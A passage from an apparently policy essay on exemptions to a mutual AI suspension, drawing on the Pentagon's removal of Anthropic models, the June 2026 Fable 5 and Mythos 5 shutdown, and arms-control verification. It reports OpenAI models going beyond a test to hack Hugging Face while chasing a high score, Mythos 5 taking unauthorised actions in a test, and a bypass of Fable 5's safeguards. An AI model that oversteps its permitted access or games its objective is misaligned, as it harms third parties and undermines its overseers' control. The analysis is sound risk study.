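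Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, told Alper that he expected "a flurry of waiver requests". He had in mind mainly vendors who could not prove that they had removed Claude, for instance because their software might contain open-source code from Anthropic, rather than generals who could not fight without it. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) described the same difficulty. Because software companies subcontract to one another, a user may not know that an application uses Anthropic's model. A supplier might therefore ask for a waiver without knowing whether it needs one.

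Meanwhile the deadline moved back by 33 days. Six months from Hegseth's announcement would have ended on 27 August, but Davies's 180 days ran to 2 September. On 2 April she issued a second memo, almost identical except that it no longer called Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk". It restarted the 180 days, which moved the deadline to 29 September. The delay was short by the standards of government software, but every unit got it without having to show that it needed more time.

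Passing the order down took much of the time. The Air Force didn't issue its own version, which was less than a page long, until 21 May. On 9 July, its research laboratory sent contractors a notice asking them to report all their uses of Anthropic by 1 August and remove them by 1 September. A contractor who first learned of the order from that notice had 54 days to complete the removal. An organisation that starts late is more likely to reach the deadline without a substitute, and it can then truthfully claim to need a waiver.

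One part of the Defense Department appears to have been adding Anthropic's technology while others removed it. In April, Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing two sources, reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the department, was using Mythos Preview, then the company's most powerful model. Axios wrote that the government's need for cybersecurity seemed to outweigh the feud, and that the military was broadening its use of Anthropic's tools while arguing in court that they threatened national security. It is not publicly known whether Davies had granted the NSA a waiver.

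In late August, according to the Turkish outlet Harici, Michael said that over 90% of the classified work had moved to other models. On 10 September he told reporters that the share was about 90%, that Maven and the rest of the Palantir work had moved "months ago", and that the remainder would follow by the end of the month. Both figures are too rough to show that work had stalled, but they give no sign of progress on the last tenth either. As of early December there was no public account of whether the Pentagon met the 29 September deadline, how many waivers units had requested, or how many Davies had granted. It is therefore unclear whether the last tenth was merely slow to move or consisted of uses that nobody could replace.

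A federal judge in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic over the summer, and in September the appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. In October, 17 former national-security officials asked the appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the risk label was a pretext for punishing the company (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*). If they are right, the Pentagon had a reason to want the removal to look easy that a defence ministry under a mutual suspension would not have.

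Still, Claude lost most of its apparent indispensability within about six months. At a conference, Michael predicted minimal disruption because the department had already begun to adopt other systems, MeriTalk reported. By September he was saying that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster. He also said the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on one model. He was defending his own policy, so he may have overstated how satisfied users were. But if the Palantir work had moved months earlier, a claim in March that Maven could not do without Claude would have justified a waiver of a few months at most.

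Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* cites a source close to Palantir who said that swapping one model for another is simple. The slow part is rebuilding what people have attached to the old model, getting security approval for the replacement and retraining users. Kahn said that installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon "takes months and months and months". She also worried that staff would keep checking for Claude's typical mistakes while the new model made different ones.

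A suspension would be much harder on users than the Pentagon's removal of one frontier model. The Pentagon replaced that model with other frontier models, which a suspension of all such models would also have stopped. The removal shows that an organisation can end its dependence on one supplier fairly quickly, but it is little evidence of how long the same analysts would take to adapt to much weaker software or none.

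### Waivers and essential work elsewhere

Civilian rules for federal AI apply a similar test and leave more of the decision to the agency using it. In March 2024 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-24-10, which told agencies to apply safeguards such as testing and impact assessments to AI that affected people's safety or rights. Agencies had to stop using any such system that did not comply by 1 December 2024. But an agency's own chief AI officer could waive a safeguard that would increase risk overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". OMB could also extend the deadline by up to a year for a particular use.

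The more an agency relies on a system, the more an interruption would impede its operations, and the easier this waiver is to justify. The official who signs the waiver also works for the agency whose operations are at stake. M-24-10 did require each agency to report its waivers to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary of them, and the Pentagon has disclosed less than that about its own waivers.

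In April 2025 the Trump administration replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21, which applied to "high-impact" AI, kept much the same waiver test, and gave agencies a year to implement its safeguards. This moved the deadline for risky systems to comply or stop from December 2024 to April 2026. An agency that had spent 2024 looking for a replacement system would have looked sooner than it needed to, and may be slower to start next time. Neither memorandum covers AI in national security systems, so the armed forces' most sensitive uses needed no waiver.

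During the Covid-19 pandemic, American officials had to decide quickly which work could not stop. On 19 March 2020 the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published guidance on essential workers in 16 sectors of critical infrastructure, including health care, energy, food and finance. Its revised list, published nine days later, included workers at gun shops and shooting ranges. The guidance was advisory, but many states drew on it when they wrote their own orders. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, counted more than 55 million workers in the industries it classed as essential, roughly a third of all workers in the United States.

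Lobbying explains some of this breadth, but the way businesses depend on one another explains much more. A hospital needs electricity, the power station needs spare parts, and the parts maker needs lorry drivers, who need somewhere to eat. Each addition follows reasonably from the one before. An exemption for a hospital's AI model would spread in the same way. The hospital would need the data centre that runs the model, the cloud company's engineers, their debugging tools and, before long, permission to retrain the model when the hospital buys a new scanner. If the engineers rely on a frontier coding model, they will want an exemption for that too.

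The pandemic lists are weaker evidence about how exemptions change over a long suspension. Officials expected the closures to last weeks, and few businesses had time to let their substitutes decay so that they would qualify for an exemption. The lists do show how far a category can stretch in its first days, even without cheating, when nobody has an inventory of what depends on what.

In a narrower case from biology, the US government paused federal funding in October 2014 for experiments that it expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. The head of a funding agency could exempt a project that was "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security". The pause stopped 21 projects. Francis Collins, then director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), told the *New York Times* in 2017 that his agency had since exempted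 ten of them, five on influenza and five on MERS. The first exemptions came in December 2014, about two months into the three-year pause.

Nearly half of the 21 paused projects resumed under an exemption, some almost at once. NIH, which funded the projects, may have been too generous to its own scientists, but there were good arguments for exempting several of the MERS projects. The virus was killing people in the Middle East, and researchers needed an animal that could catch it to test drugs and vaccines, because ordinary laboratory mice did not. Some exemptions also corrected the scope of the original pause, which was broad. With so few projects, officials could consider the purpose of each one, but a government that suspended AI might receive thousands of applications in the first week.

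### Separating real need from convenience

Refusing every claim of critical use would kill people. If a hospital can no longer staff its intensive-care ward without a monitoring model, the patients are in the same danger whether or not the managers should have kept more nurses. An army at war faces a similar problem. Analysts who have not sorted reports by hand for a year will miss things if they lose the software overnight, and civilians near a target may be harmed as a result. Kahn worried about unfamiliar errors even in a planned change from one good model to another.

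A strict rule might also get less compliance than a lenient one. If A expects B to reject every application, A's officials have reason to hide their dependence or refuse to sign. Some claimants will also have done nothing wrong. A small hospital, for example, may have bought the only scan-reading software on the market and had no older version to keep.

A real need for AI can still be temporary, because much of the harm comes from sudden withdrawal and shrinks as people retrain and hire. The Pentagon's experience suggests that months were enough for much of its work, given good replacements. A hospital that can show that losing the model tomorrow would endanger patients has made a case for short-term use. To keep using the model in two years, it would have to show that it still needs it and explain what it has tried in the meantime.

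The most direct evidence would be a trial without the system. A hospital could switch off its monitoring model on one ward for a weekend, with extra staff standing by, and compare missed alarms and response times with those on a similar ward. If nurses catch nearly everything, the model is probably only a convenience. If they miss a dangerous change in a patient's breathing that the model would have flagged, the need is real, and the result also shows how many extra nurses would remove it. A party that wants an exemption could make its own trial fail, for instance by understaffing the ward, so the trial would need an observer from outside the hospital.

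Records from before the negotiations are harder to manipulate. Anthropic's one-sided shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 lasted several weeks. A customer that kept working during that time by switching to an older model would struggle to argue a few months later that it could not survive a similar interruption. Staff rosters, software licences and outage reports could provide similar evidence for other systems and show when the dependence began. An agency that dismissed its last trained analysts after the talks started would look more suspect than one that had lost them years before.

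A waiver body can also learn from what a claimant tells other audiences. In the spring of 2026, Pentagon officials called Anthropic indispensable but also predicted that removing it would cause minimal disruption. Both statements may have been sincere, since the first concerned an abrupt loss of access and the second a planned transition. But a waiver body that heard only the first would grant a longer exemption than one that heard both.

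Money spent on a substitute is another sign. A unit that needs an exemption only until its replacement is ready should have a budget for the replacement, someone in charge of it and a completion date, and it should have something to demonstrate by the first renewal. If it applies for a third year with the same claim that it has no viable alternative, and has spent nothing on finding one, the claim may still be true, but the unit has chosen to leave it that way.

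## Why exempted systems can be the most capable ones

An organisation can prove that it needs an AI system without proving that the system is safe. A hospital may have no substitute for its scan-reading software, and an intelligence agency may have none for a model that can break into foreign networks, but State B has reason to fear only the agency's model.

The critical-use test may even favour the agency over the hospital. The hospital might have a substitute, because several products can usually read a scan. But if the agency uses the world's best model for finding software flaws, it can truthfully say that any replacement would miss flaws that this one finds.

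In June 2026 the US government forced two frontier models offline and then let selected users back on, starting with the version that had fewer safeguards.

### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, runs alongside *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that check for risky requests about hacking, biology or chemistry and attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier detects one, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. For Mythos 5, Anthropic lifted the hacking safeguards and gave access only to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers.

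Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that more than 95% of Fable sessions never involved the older model, and that in those sessions Fable performed effectively as well as Mythos. The two versions therefore differed mainly in the fields where the model could do the most harm. The company described Mythos 5's cybersecurity capabilities as the strongest "of any model in the world".

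On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models kept running (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026).

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that the technique exposed none of the hacking abilities specific to Mythos.

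On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the block on Mythos 5 for more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies. His letter did not mention Fable 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reports that the controls remained for every organisation he had not approved, and that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. For four days, the approved institutions could use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, while Fable 5 was unavailable to everyone.

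Some users never lost access to an earlier model, Mythos Preview. Before the order, Anthropic had given it to roughly 200 organisations, including the US government, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*. It is not known how many kept it afterwards. Only two companies, Cisco and the industrial-security firm Dragos, officially confirmed that they had, according to heise online's *Anthropic's AI Mythos*. The EU's cybersecurity agency, which Anthropic had invited to join the programme, learned that it would not get access. Anthropic did not disclose how it chose the organisations.

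One government imposed this shutdown on a company in its own country, and no rival promised anything in return. The order also had a different purpose from most proposals for a mutual suspension. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for it: a power to control emerging technologies essential to national security, and the risk that the models would reach military-intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The government was worried about foreign access and misuse, and neither ground concerned *loss of control*, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot reliably stop it.

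If misuse is the concern, it makes sense to bring Mythos 5 back first, because officials can vet a hundred institutions but not the hundreds of millions of people who, by Anthropic's count, could use Fable 5. The gap was short, and officials were already moving towards releasing Fable 5 when Mythos 5 returned, so the episode is weak evidence about how long such an imbalance would last in a real suspension. It does show how the imbalance can arise without bad faith, since officials chose the users they trusted most, and those users wanted the model without its restrictions.

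That summer, on the day of Lutnick's letter, OpenAI similarly released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners. Anthropic has since released a successor to its own model, which Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes as still restricted to vetted organisations.

### Agencies want the newest model

Security agencies compete with foreign agencies, so they have reason to want the best model available. In January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. He told officials to arrange with suppliers for the latest models to reach the armed forces within 30 days of public release, and to make this a primary criterion in buying models. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". (*Alignment* is the degree to which an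 AI system does what its developers and users intend.)

President Trump extended the policy to the intelligence agencies in June. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs them to make the most advanced frontier models broadly available to their staff "without delay".

The same memorandum contains evidence that agencies did not yet have the best systems. It orders a procurement review to close the gap between publicly available models and those that national-security staff can use. Slow purchasing and security approval had left many officials with older models than they could use at home. If a suspension had begun in 2025, many of the exempt systems might have been a generation behind.

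That gap may be closing, and in some agencies it may have reversed. Axios reported in April that the NSA was using Mythos Preview, a model the public could not get. An executive order of 2 June then created a voluntary scheme under which the government may see frontier models before release. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises developers to consider allowing for up to 30 days of government access.

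A mutual suspension would give agencies another reason to pick their strongest systems. Suppose State A's intelligence service runs forty models and the agreement lets it keep five. It will keep the five that can do the most, and if one general model can replace ten specialised ones, it will choose that model first. A limit on the number of exempt systems could therefore raise their average capability.

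### Fewer restrictions and fewer outside checks

Developers restrict public models because they cannot tell who is using them. Someone who asks a model to find the weak points in a hospital's network may work for the hospital or be planning to extort it. Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, because blocking more broadly lets fewer harmful ones through.

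Cyber defenders can hardly work under rules that make models refuse their requests. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, the company had to use a Chinese model for its investigation because American models refused too many of the necessary requests, according to a letter that five US senators (2026) sent to the administration on 3 August. A cyber-defence agency that applied for an exemption would therefore have good reason to ask for a model without these restrictions.

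Armed forces have also asked for models with fewer restrictions. Hegseth's strategy calls for models free from "usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* describes versions that "refuse less" when they handle classified material. The company says these versions went through the same safety testing as its other models. Fewer refusals mainly increase what a malicious user could do with the system. A model that will summarise a secret document is not more likely to escape from its operators as a result.

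NSPM-11 also requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that the armed forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Commanders have reason to want this, because a supplier in a contract dispute could otherwise switch off their software during a war. But if an exempt model began to behave dangerously, its developer, who probably understands it best, could not stop it remotely and would have to rely on the government to do so.

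Outsiders also find it harder to examine secret systems. Researchers at another company found the flaw in Fable 5 that led to the June order. Before releasing the model, Anthropic had run an external competition in which participants spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a *universal jailbreak*, a technique that makes a model behave as if it had no safeguards. None found one, although Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. An agency could not open a classified model to a competition like that.

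Testers with security clearances could evaluate exempted systems, and some of them would be very good. But the June executive order has the NSA administer classified benchmarks for frontier models, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). The agency would then be testing the kind of models it also wants to use. Its testers might be strict, but few people outside government could tell whether they were.

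Even members of Congress had trouble following the June shutdown. The five senators complained that the Commerce Department had cited an undisclosed security concern and then negotiated privately with Anthropic for eighteen days. They asked whether independent experts could take part in the benchmarking and under what legal authority. Such questions would be even harder to ask about an exempt military model than about these commercial products.

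### Where idle chips and engineers could go

A suspension leaves developers with equipment they cannot use. Suppose companies in State A own a million AI chips, and exempt defence projects use 50,000 of them. When the suspension begins, the other 950,000 stand idle. They lose value every month, and the companies still have to pay for the buildings and thousands of engineers. The defence ministry is now the only customer that may run a frontier model. If a tenth of the idle chips move to its projects, those projects will have 145,000 chips, nearly three times as many as before.

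During a suspension, exempt projects could become the only ones in the country still advancing frontier AI. Even if the defence ministry's models were a year behind when the suspension began, they might be the most capable by the end of it, because the commercial models would not have improved.

No such transfer is publicly known from the shutdowns and training pauses of 2026, but Anthropic showed how fast a company can reassign people. In the month before Fable 5's launch, it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards by moving them from other teams. Starting in April, it also moved about 150 product engineers to security work (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

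Some arrangements for moving staff and chips into government already exist or are being prepared. When the June controls ended, Anthropic promised teams for "shared government priorities" and "a significant compute allocation" for government testing and research. The purpose was AI security, not building weapons. NSPM-11 orders a plan for secure government computing centres and a reserve of AI specialists from outside government. During a suspension, a ministry could use arrangements like these to take in people and chips that companies no longer needed.

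The transfer would take time, because engineers need security clearances and a commercial data centre needs new protection before it can hold secrets. A suspension of a few weeks would probably end before much had moved, but a two-year suspension would leave plenty of time. If the exemption lets the defence ministry run models but not train them, extra chips would not directly give it a stronger model, though they would let it run more AI agents on research into one.

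### How much danger a suspension removes

A simple example shows when exemptions matter. Suppose a country has 100 AI workloads, each a model doing one job for one organisation. A workload's hazard is its expected harm, which is the chance that something goes badly wrong multiplied by the damage if it does. The suspension stops 95 ordinary workloads, with a hazard of 1 unit each, and exempts five with a hazard of 50 units each.

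Before the suspension, the total danger is 95 + (5 × 50) = 345 units. The suspension removes 95 of them, or about 28%. A government could truthfully announce that it had switched off 95% of its AI workloads while nearly three-quarters of the danger remained.

The 50 is an invented number, and the result depends heavily on it:

| Hazard of each exempt workload | Total before the suspension | Share that the suspension removes |
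|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95.5 | over 99% |
| 1 | 100 | 95% |
| 10 | 145 | 66% |
| 19 | 190 | 50% |
| 50 | 345 | 28% |
| 100 | 595 | 16% |

If the exempt workloads are no more dangerous than the rest, the exemptions reduce the benefit of the suspension by only 5%, and a negotiator should grant them without much argument. If they are less dangerous, as a system that reads scans may be, the reduction is close to zero. But if each exempt workload is 19 times as dangerous as an ordinary one, half the hazard remains, because there are 19 ordinary workloads for every exempt one.

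These figures hold only if the five exempt systems stay as they are. If chips and staff move to them and the hazard of each rises 38%, from 50 units to 69, the total returns to its original 345 (5 × 69), cancelling the benefit of switching off the other 95.

Adding up hazards is also a simplification. If the main fear is one catastrophic failure that only the country's most capable model could cause, switching off 95 weaker systems barely changes the risk. If the fear is everyday crime, a public model with millions of anonymous users may be more dangerous than a stronger one that twenty vetted analysts use. In that case, the right number for an exempt workload might be below 1, even though its model is more powerful.

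### Misuse and loss of control

Whether an exemption is dangerous depends on what the parties want to prevent. Commerce could reasonably treat a bank's security team as a safer user of Mythos 5 than an anonymous one. Vetting users does much less against loss of control, because that danger comes from the model's own behaviour, which does not improve when its owner classifies the work as defence.

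The July break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed on the 21st, is an example. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company’s Systems by Mistake* (2026) reports that the models that escaped included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, and that OpenAI had lowered their guardrails for the test. The senators' letter noted that nobody had told the models to attack another company. OpenAI called it an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*).

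Redwood Research, a safety group that OpenAI brought in afterwards, concluded that the models had been seeking a high score and found no sign of a longer-term scheme. This makes the incident less worrying, but it is little reassurance about exempt systems, because a military model also works towards goals its operators set and could pursue them by means they never approved.

The test conditions partly resembled those of an exempt cyber-defence system. The models were highly capable, had weak guardrails, and were working on hacking tasks. Agencies would request exemptions for much the same kind of system. However, a test that scores a model on successful attacks may encourage behaviour that ordinary defensive work does not.

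Mythos 5 was involved in a similar incident. In late July, a few weeks after Lutnick had cleared it for selected institutions, reports emerged that it had taken unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by Britain's AI Security Institute. Nolan reported that, according to Anthropic, the model had continued to mistake its environment for a simulation even after encountering evidence that it was connected to the live internet. At the launch in June, Anthropic's automated assessment had found a low level of misaligned behaviour, similar to that of Opus 4.8. Lutnick had judged whether the approved institutions were likely to let the model fall into the wrong hands. Even a correct judgement on that question could not have prevented the incident in the British test.

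### Narrow systems and closed networks

Many exemptions would probably be harmless, because much of the software that hospitals and power companies might ask to keep does only one job. A program that estimates the chance of a tumour from an image cannot write code or send messages, and one that forecasts tomorrow's demand for electricity only produces numbers. Such systems belong near the top of the table, where exemptions pose almost no risk.

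An exemption for "hospital AI" could cover a frontier model. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced plans to build Mythos 5 into the security products that protect hospitals, utilities and banks. Mythos would run in the background on a set task, and the user would receive only the result, such as a list of suggested repairs.

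This design does a lot to prevent misuse, because a hospital employee cannot ask the model for an attack. It probably also helps somewhat against loss of control, since the model has a defined task and Anthropic says that it and its partners check that the model stays within it. But the product still runs the same powerful model, and a negotiator who assigned it a hazard of 0.1 because a hospital had bought it would be ignoring that.

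Military systems may have better protection than commercial ones. Armed forces keep their most secret networks physically separate from the internet, screen the people who use them and hold named commanders responsible. NSPM-11 requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable, defines controllability as the ability to monitor and correct a system, and orders standard testing methods. A model on a closed network could not easily have done what OpenAI's models did in July. In response to the incidents, Anthropic cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default.

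However, isolation would make some exempt systems useless. A model that defends a government's public websites has to connect to them, and one that spies on foreign networks has to reach those networks. The systems that B fears most are among the hardest to isolate. Restricted access can also fail for ordinary reasons. The OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026) records that unauthorised users reached Mythos through an outside contractor in the spring. Mythos was a commercial service and not a classified network, but government agencies also use contractors.

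Supervision depends on how much time an agency gives its testers. Hegseth's strategy requires officials to remove "blockers" from testing, certification and other processes, and it creates a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law. It also aims to give three million military and civilian staff access to leading models at every classification level. If the department fields each new model within 30 days, testers will have little time to learn how it behaves.

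A well-tested model used by a few analysts on a sealed network might be less dangerous than the public version of the same model. An agent fielded a month after its release, with access to foreign networks, might be far more dangerous. An exemption for "defence" would cover both, so some proposals would also cap the capability of any exempt system.

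## Why a rival cannot easily tell an exemption from cheating

A cap on the capability of exempt systems reassures State B only if B can check that State A complies. B can learn a lot about A's data centres from outside, but very little about what they are computing.

### What shows from outside

Suppose A has three data centres that each draw 10 megawatts (MW). One runs models for a chain of hospitals, another is the exempt missile-warning centre, and A is secretly training a new frontier model in the third. All three are large buildings with few windows, a substation, rows of cooling units and fibre-optic cables, and A bought the same chips for all of them.

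B could probably locate all three. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes how satellite and infrared images, suppliers' records, news reports and social media posts can help reveal a data centre. Electricity use gives B a rough idea of a site's size. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 H100 chips draw about 130 MW, so each of A's 10 MW sites could hold roughly 7,700. But a steady 10 MW load does not prove that a building contains AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) points out that smelters, paper mills and large hospital campuses can use as much.

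Clues like these are most useful for finding undeclared sites. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) considers a cheater who hides AI chips inside ordinary American businesses. A cluster of about 2,000 chips would draw 3.3 MW, and fewer than a thousand US sites use enough power for that to be under a fifth of their load. The analysis leaves out declared data centres because a treaty would already cover them. But an exempt site is declared, so A doesn't need to hide it. As B gets better at finding secret sites, A has more reason to cheat at an exempt one instead.

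A's compliance depends on which model the chips run, what A uses the model for and whether A is improving it. A could change all three without altering the building. At the chip efficiency that Scher and colleagues assumed in their draft treaty, the missile-warning centre could reach the draft's limit on new training runs in a day and a half. At a third of that efficiency, it would need less than five days.

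Training leaves some traces. It keeps thousands of chips working in sync and moves a lot of data between them, whereas demand for a hospital's models tends to follow the working day. But a missile-warning centre also runs all night, and A could disguise the pattern by keeping the chips busy with other work. Instruments inside the data centre would give B better evidence, but A does not want B's inspectors there.

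Arms inspectors have solved a similar problem. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked identical from outside. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads emitted. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) argues that AI has no comparable test that would reveal a harmful system before it does harm. There may be no difference to measure, since an exempt copy of a model and a forbidden copy can have identical weights.

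### Distinguishability and integration

Nearly every technology has both military and civilian uses, yet states have managed to limit some weapons and not others. *Dual Use Deception*, by the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe (2023), attributes much of the difference to two properties of the technology.

They define *distinguishability* as how easily an observer can detect whether a state is pursuing military or civilian activities. It is high if the military version looks different from the civilian one, if states develop and deploy it differently, and if converting one into the other is slow. *Integration* is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, and it tends to be high when each extra use is cheap. A rival has to look more closely when distinguishability is low, and will see more unrelated secrets in the process if integration is high.

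Vaynman and Volpe assessed 24 technologies, from early firearms to cyber weapons. Some changed enough over time to count twice, which gave 29 cases.

| | Military and civilian uses easy to tell apart | Hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Long-range rockets after 1970: agreements with varied kinds of verification | Nuclear technology: an agreement with intrusive inspections |
| **Many uses** | Warships: agreements that each side checked with its own intelligence | Cyber weapons, later space technology: no agreement |

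They call the bottom right corner the "dead zone" because a rival needs to look closely there, but the other side would risk too much by allowing it. Only one of the five cases in that corner produced a treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification system and was secretly violated by the Soviet Union.

Rockets moved from one part of the table to another over time. In 1964 the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for its missiles and its space programme. The United States wanted to inspect both before agreeing to a freeze on missiles, the Soviets refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s the missiles stood in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and took off from well-known sites. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) credit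 better spy satellites for the agreement. If they are right, better sensors might help B. If the visible differences between missiles and space rockets mattered more, A would have to make its exempt sites look different from the others.

A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also dock with it to sabotage it. When the superpowers discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons in the late 1970s, the Soviets wanted it to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans replied that they would never use the shuttle as a weapon, but they struggled to devise a way for the Soviets to verify this. A country that used an AI exemption honestly would have the same trouble proving it to a rival.

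Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are also hard to tell apart, since the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. A US official wrote in 1967 that intelligence could often find nuclear facilities, but "what goes on in those facilities is usually impossible to determine without inspection". States accepted inspectors partly because inspecting a nuclear plant reveals little about the rest of a country's armed forces.

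AI does badly on nearly every attribute that would help a rival tell an exemption from cheating. Exempt and forbidden systems can share chips, buildings and even a base model, and converting one into the other can take minutes. AI is also spreading through both armies and economies. Vaynman and Volpe predict that attempts to control military AI will fail for these reasons.

But the prediction goes beyond their evidence. They studied weapons and weapon platforms and deliberately left out components and enabling technologies, such as microprocessors, although AI resembles these more closely. The dead zone also rests on five cases that they coded themselves, and for one of them, motor vehicles, they record no attempt at an agreement. Their distinction between military and civilian activities also fits a suspension poorly, because A's missile-warning centre is military and permitted, while a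 company that trained a new chatbot would be doing something civilian and forbidden. Even if A proved that a site was military, B would not know whether it was exempt.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that rivals could verify that nobody was trying to build superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, because such a project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and would not be integrated into the economy. This is plausible if a state has switched off everything but small systems, because a huge training project would then stand out. It is much less plausible if the state has an exemption for a large defence cluster that runs frontier models, because the project could use the same chips and staff.

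### What an inspection gives away

A could settle B's doubts by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time. Coe and Vaynman asked why states so rarely allow this, given how much money arms control would save them. They argue that inspectors learn more than whether the state is cheating. A visit that confirms a military base holds no banned weapons may also show the inspectors how to attack it.

In one model, a state may secretly arm while another monitors it. An agreement requires enough monitoring to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it learns than keep the agreement. If deterring cheating takes more monitoring than the watched state can safely allow, no agreement is possible.

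The more A could gain by cheating, the more closely B must monitor to deter it. Suppose a secret programme would cost A 1 unit a month and have a 10% chance of success each month, and success would leave A 60 units better off than it would be with no agreement. The agreement leaves A 10 units better off than having none, but A loses that benefit if the programme succeeds or B detects it. If A values future gains as much as present ones, the model implies that B needs at least a 44% chance each month of detecting an unfinished programme to deter A. If success were worth 100 units, B would need 89%. A lead in frontier AI could be worth a great deal, so B would probably insist on close monitoring.

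How much monitoring A can safely allow depends on what else the site contains. Inspectors at A's hospital data centre might see patient records and some commercial secrets. At the missile-warning centre, they could learn which missiles the system fails to recognise, which would help B design one it would miss. Openness is therefore most dangerous for A at the sites where B most wants it. The danger remains even if A is complying, because such sites still hold sensitive information, as *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) notes.

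In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) applies the trade-off to an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs. A single cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. A monitor who checked its chips and network traffic could therefore learn how fast a country can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites support national security. Even summary records might reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments if an analyst combined them with satellite images and hiring data.

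Daley also argues that better monitoring technology could make agreement harder. AI tools that help B detect a forbidden run would also help B infer A's other secrets from the same data. A would respond by handing over less, B would be less certain and ask for more, and A would have more reason to worry. This is a forecast, since no such regime exists. An inspection method that revealed only a yes or a no would weaken the argument, but A would have to trust that the method revealed nothing else, even to software B might have in ten years.

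In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state can miss its rival's cheating but never sees signs of cheating when the rival is honest. That simplification is reasonable for a weapon with no innocent use, but it leaves out a problem that exemptions create, because an exempt data centre gives off such signs during its permitted work.

### How little a power reading tells B

Suppose B thinks there is a 10% chance that A is using the missile-warning centre for forbidden training. Then the centre's electricity use rises. If A is cheating, the chance of such a rise is 90%. But an honest A might also use more power, perhaps because tension with a third country has increased or summer heat has increased the need for cooling. Suppose the chance of a rise in that case is 60%.

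Bayes' rule gives the new estimate. B divides the probability that A is cheating and power rises by the total probability that power rises:

(0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) = 0.09 ÷ 0.63 ≈ 14%

B was 90% confident that A was honest and is now 86% confident. Its confidence fell so little because A's power use is only one and a half times as likely to rise if A is cheating as if it is honest. If B kept watching, six independent readings like this one would raise its estimate that A is cheating above 50%. But monthly readings from one site are not independent. If A is using more power because of a crisis on its border, it will probably use more next month for the same reason.

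If power use stays flat, the estimate falls to just under 3%. But A could keep it flat by running the chips at full load from the day the agreement starts, and B would then learn nothing from the flat reading.

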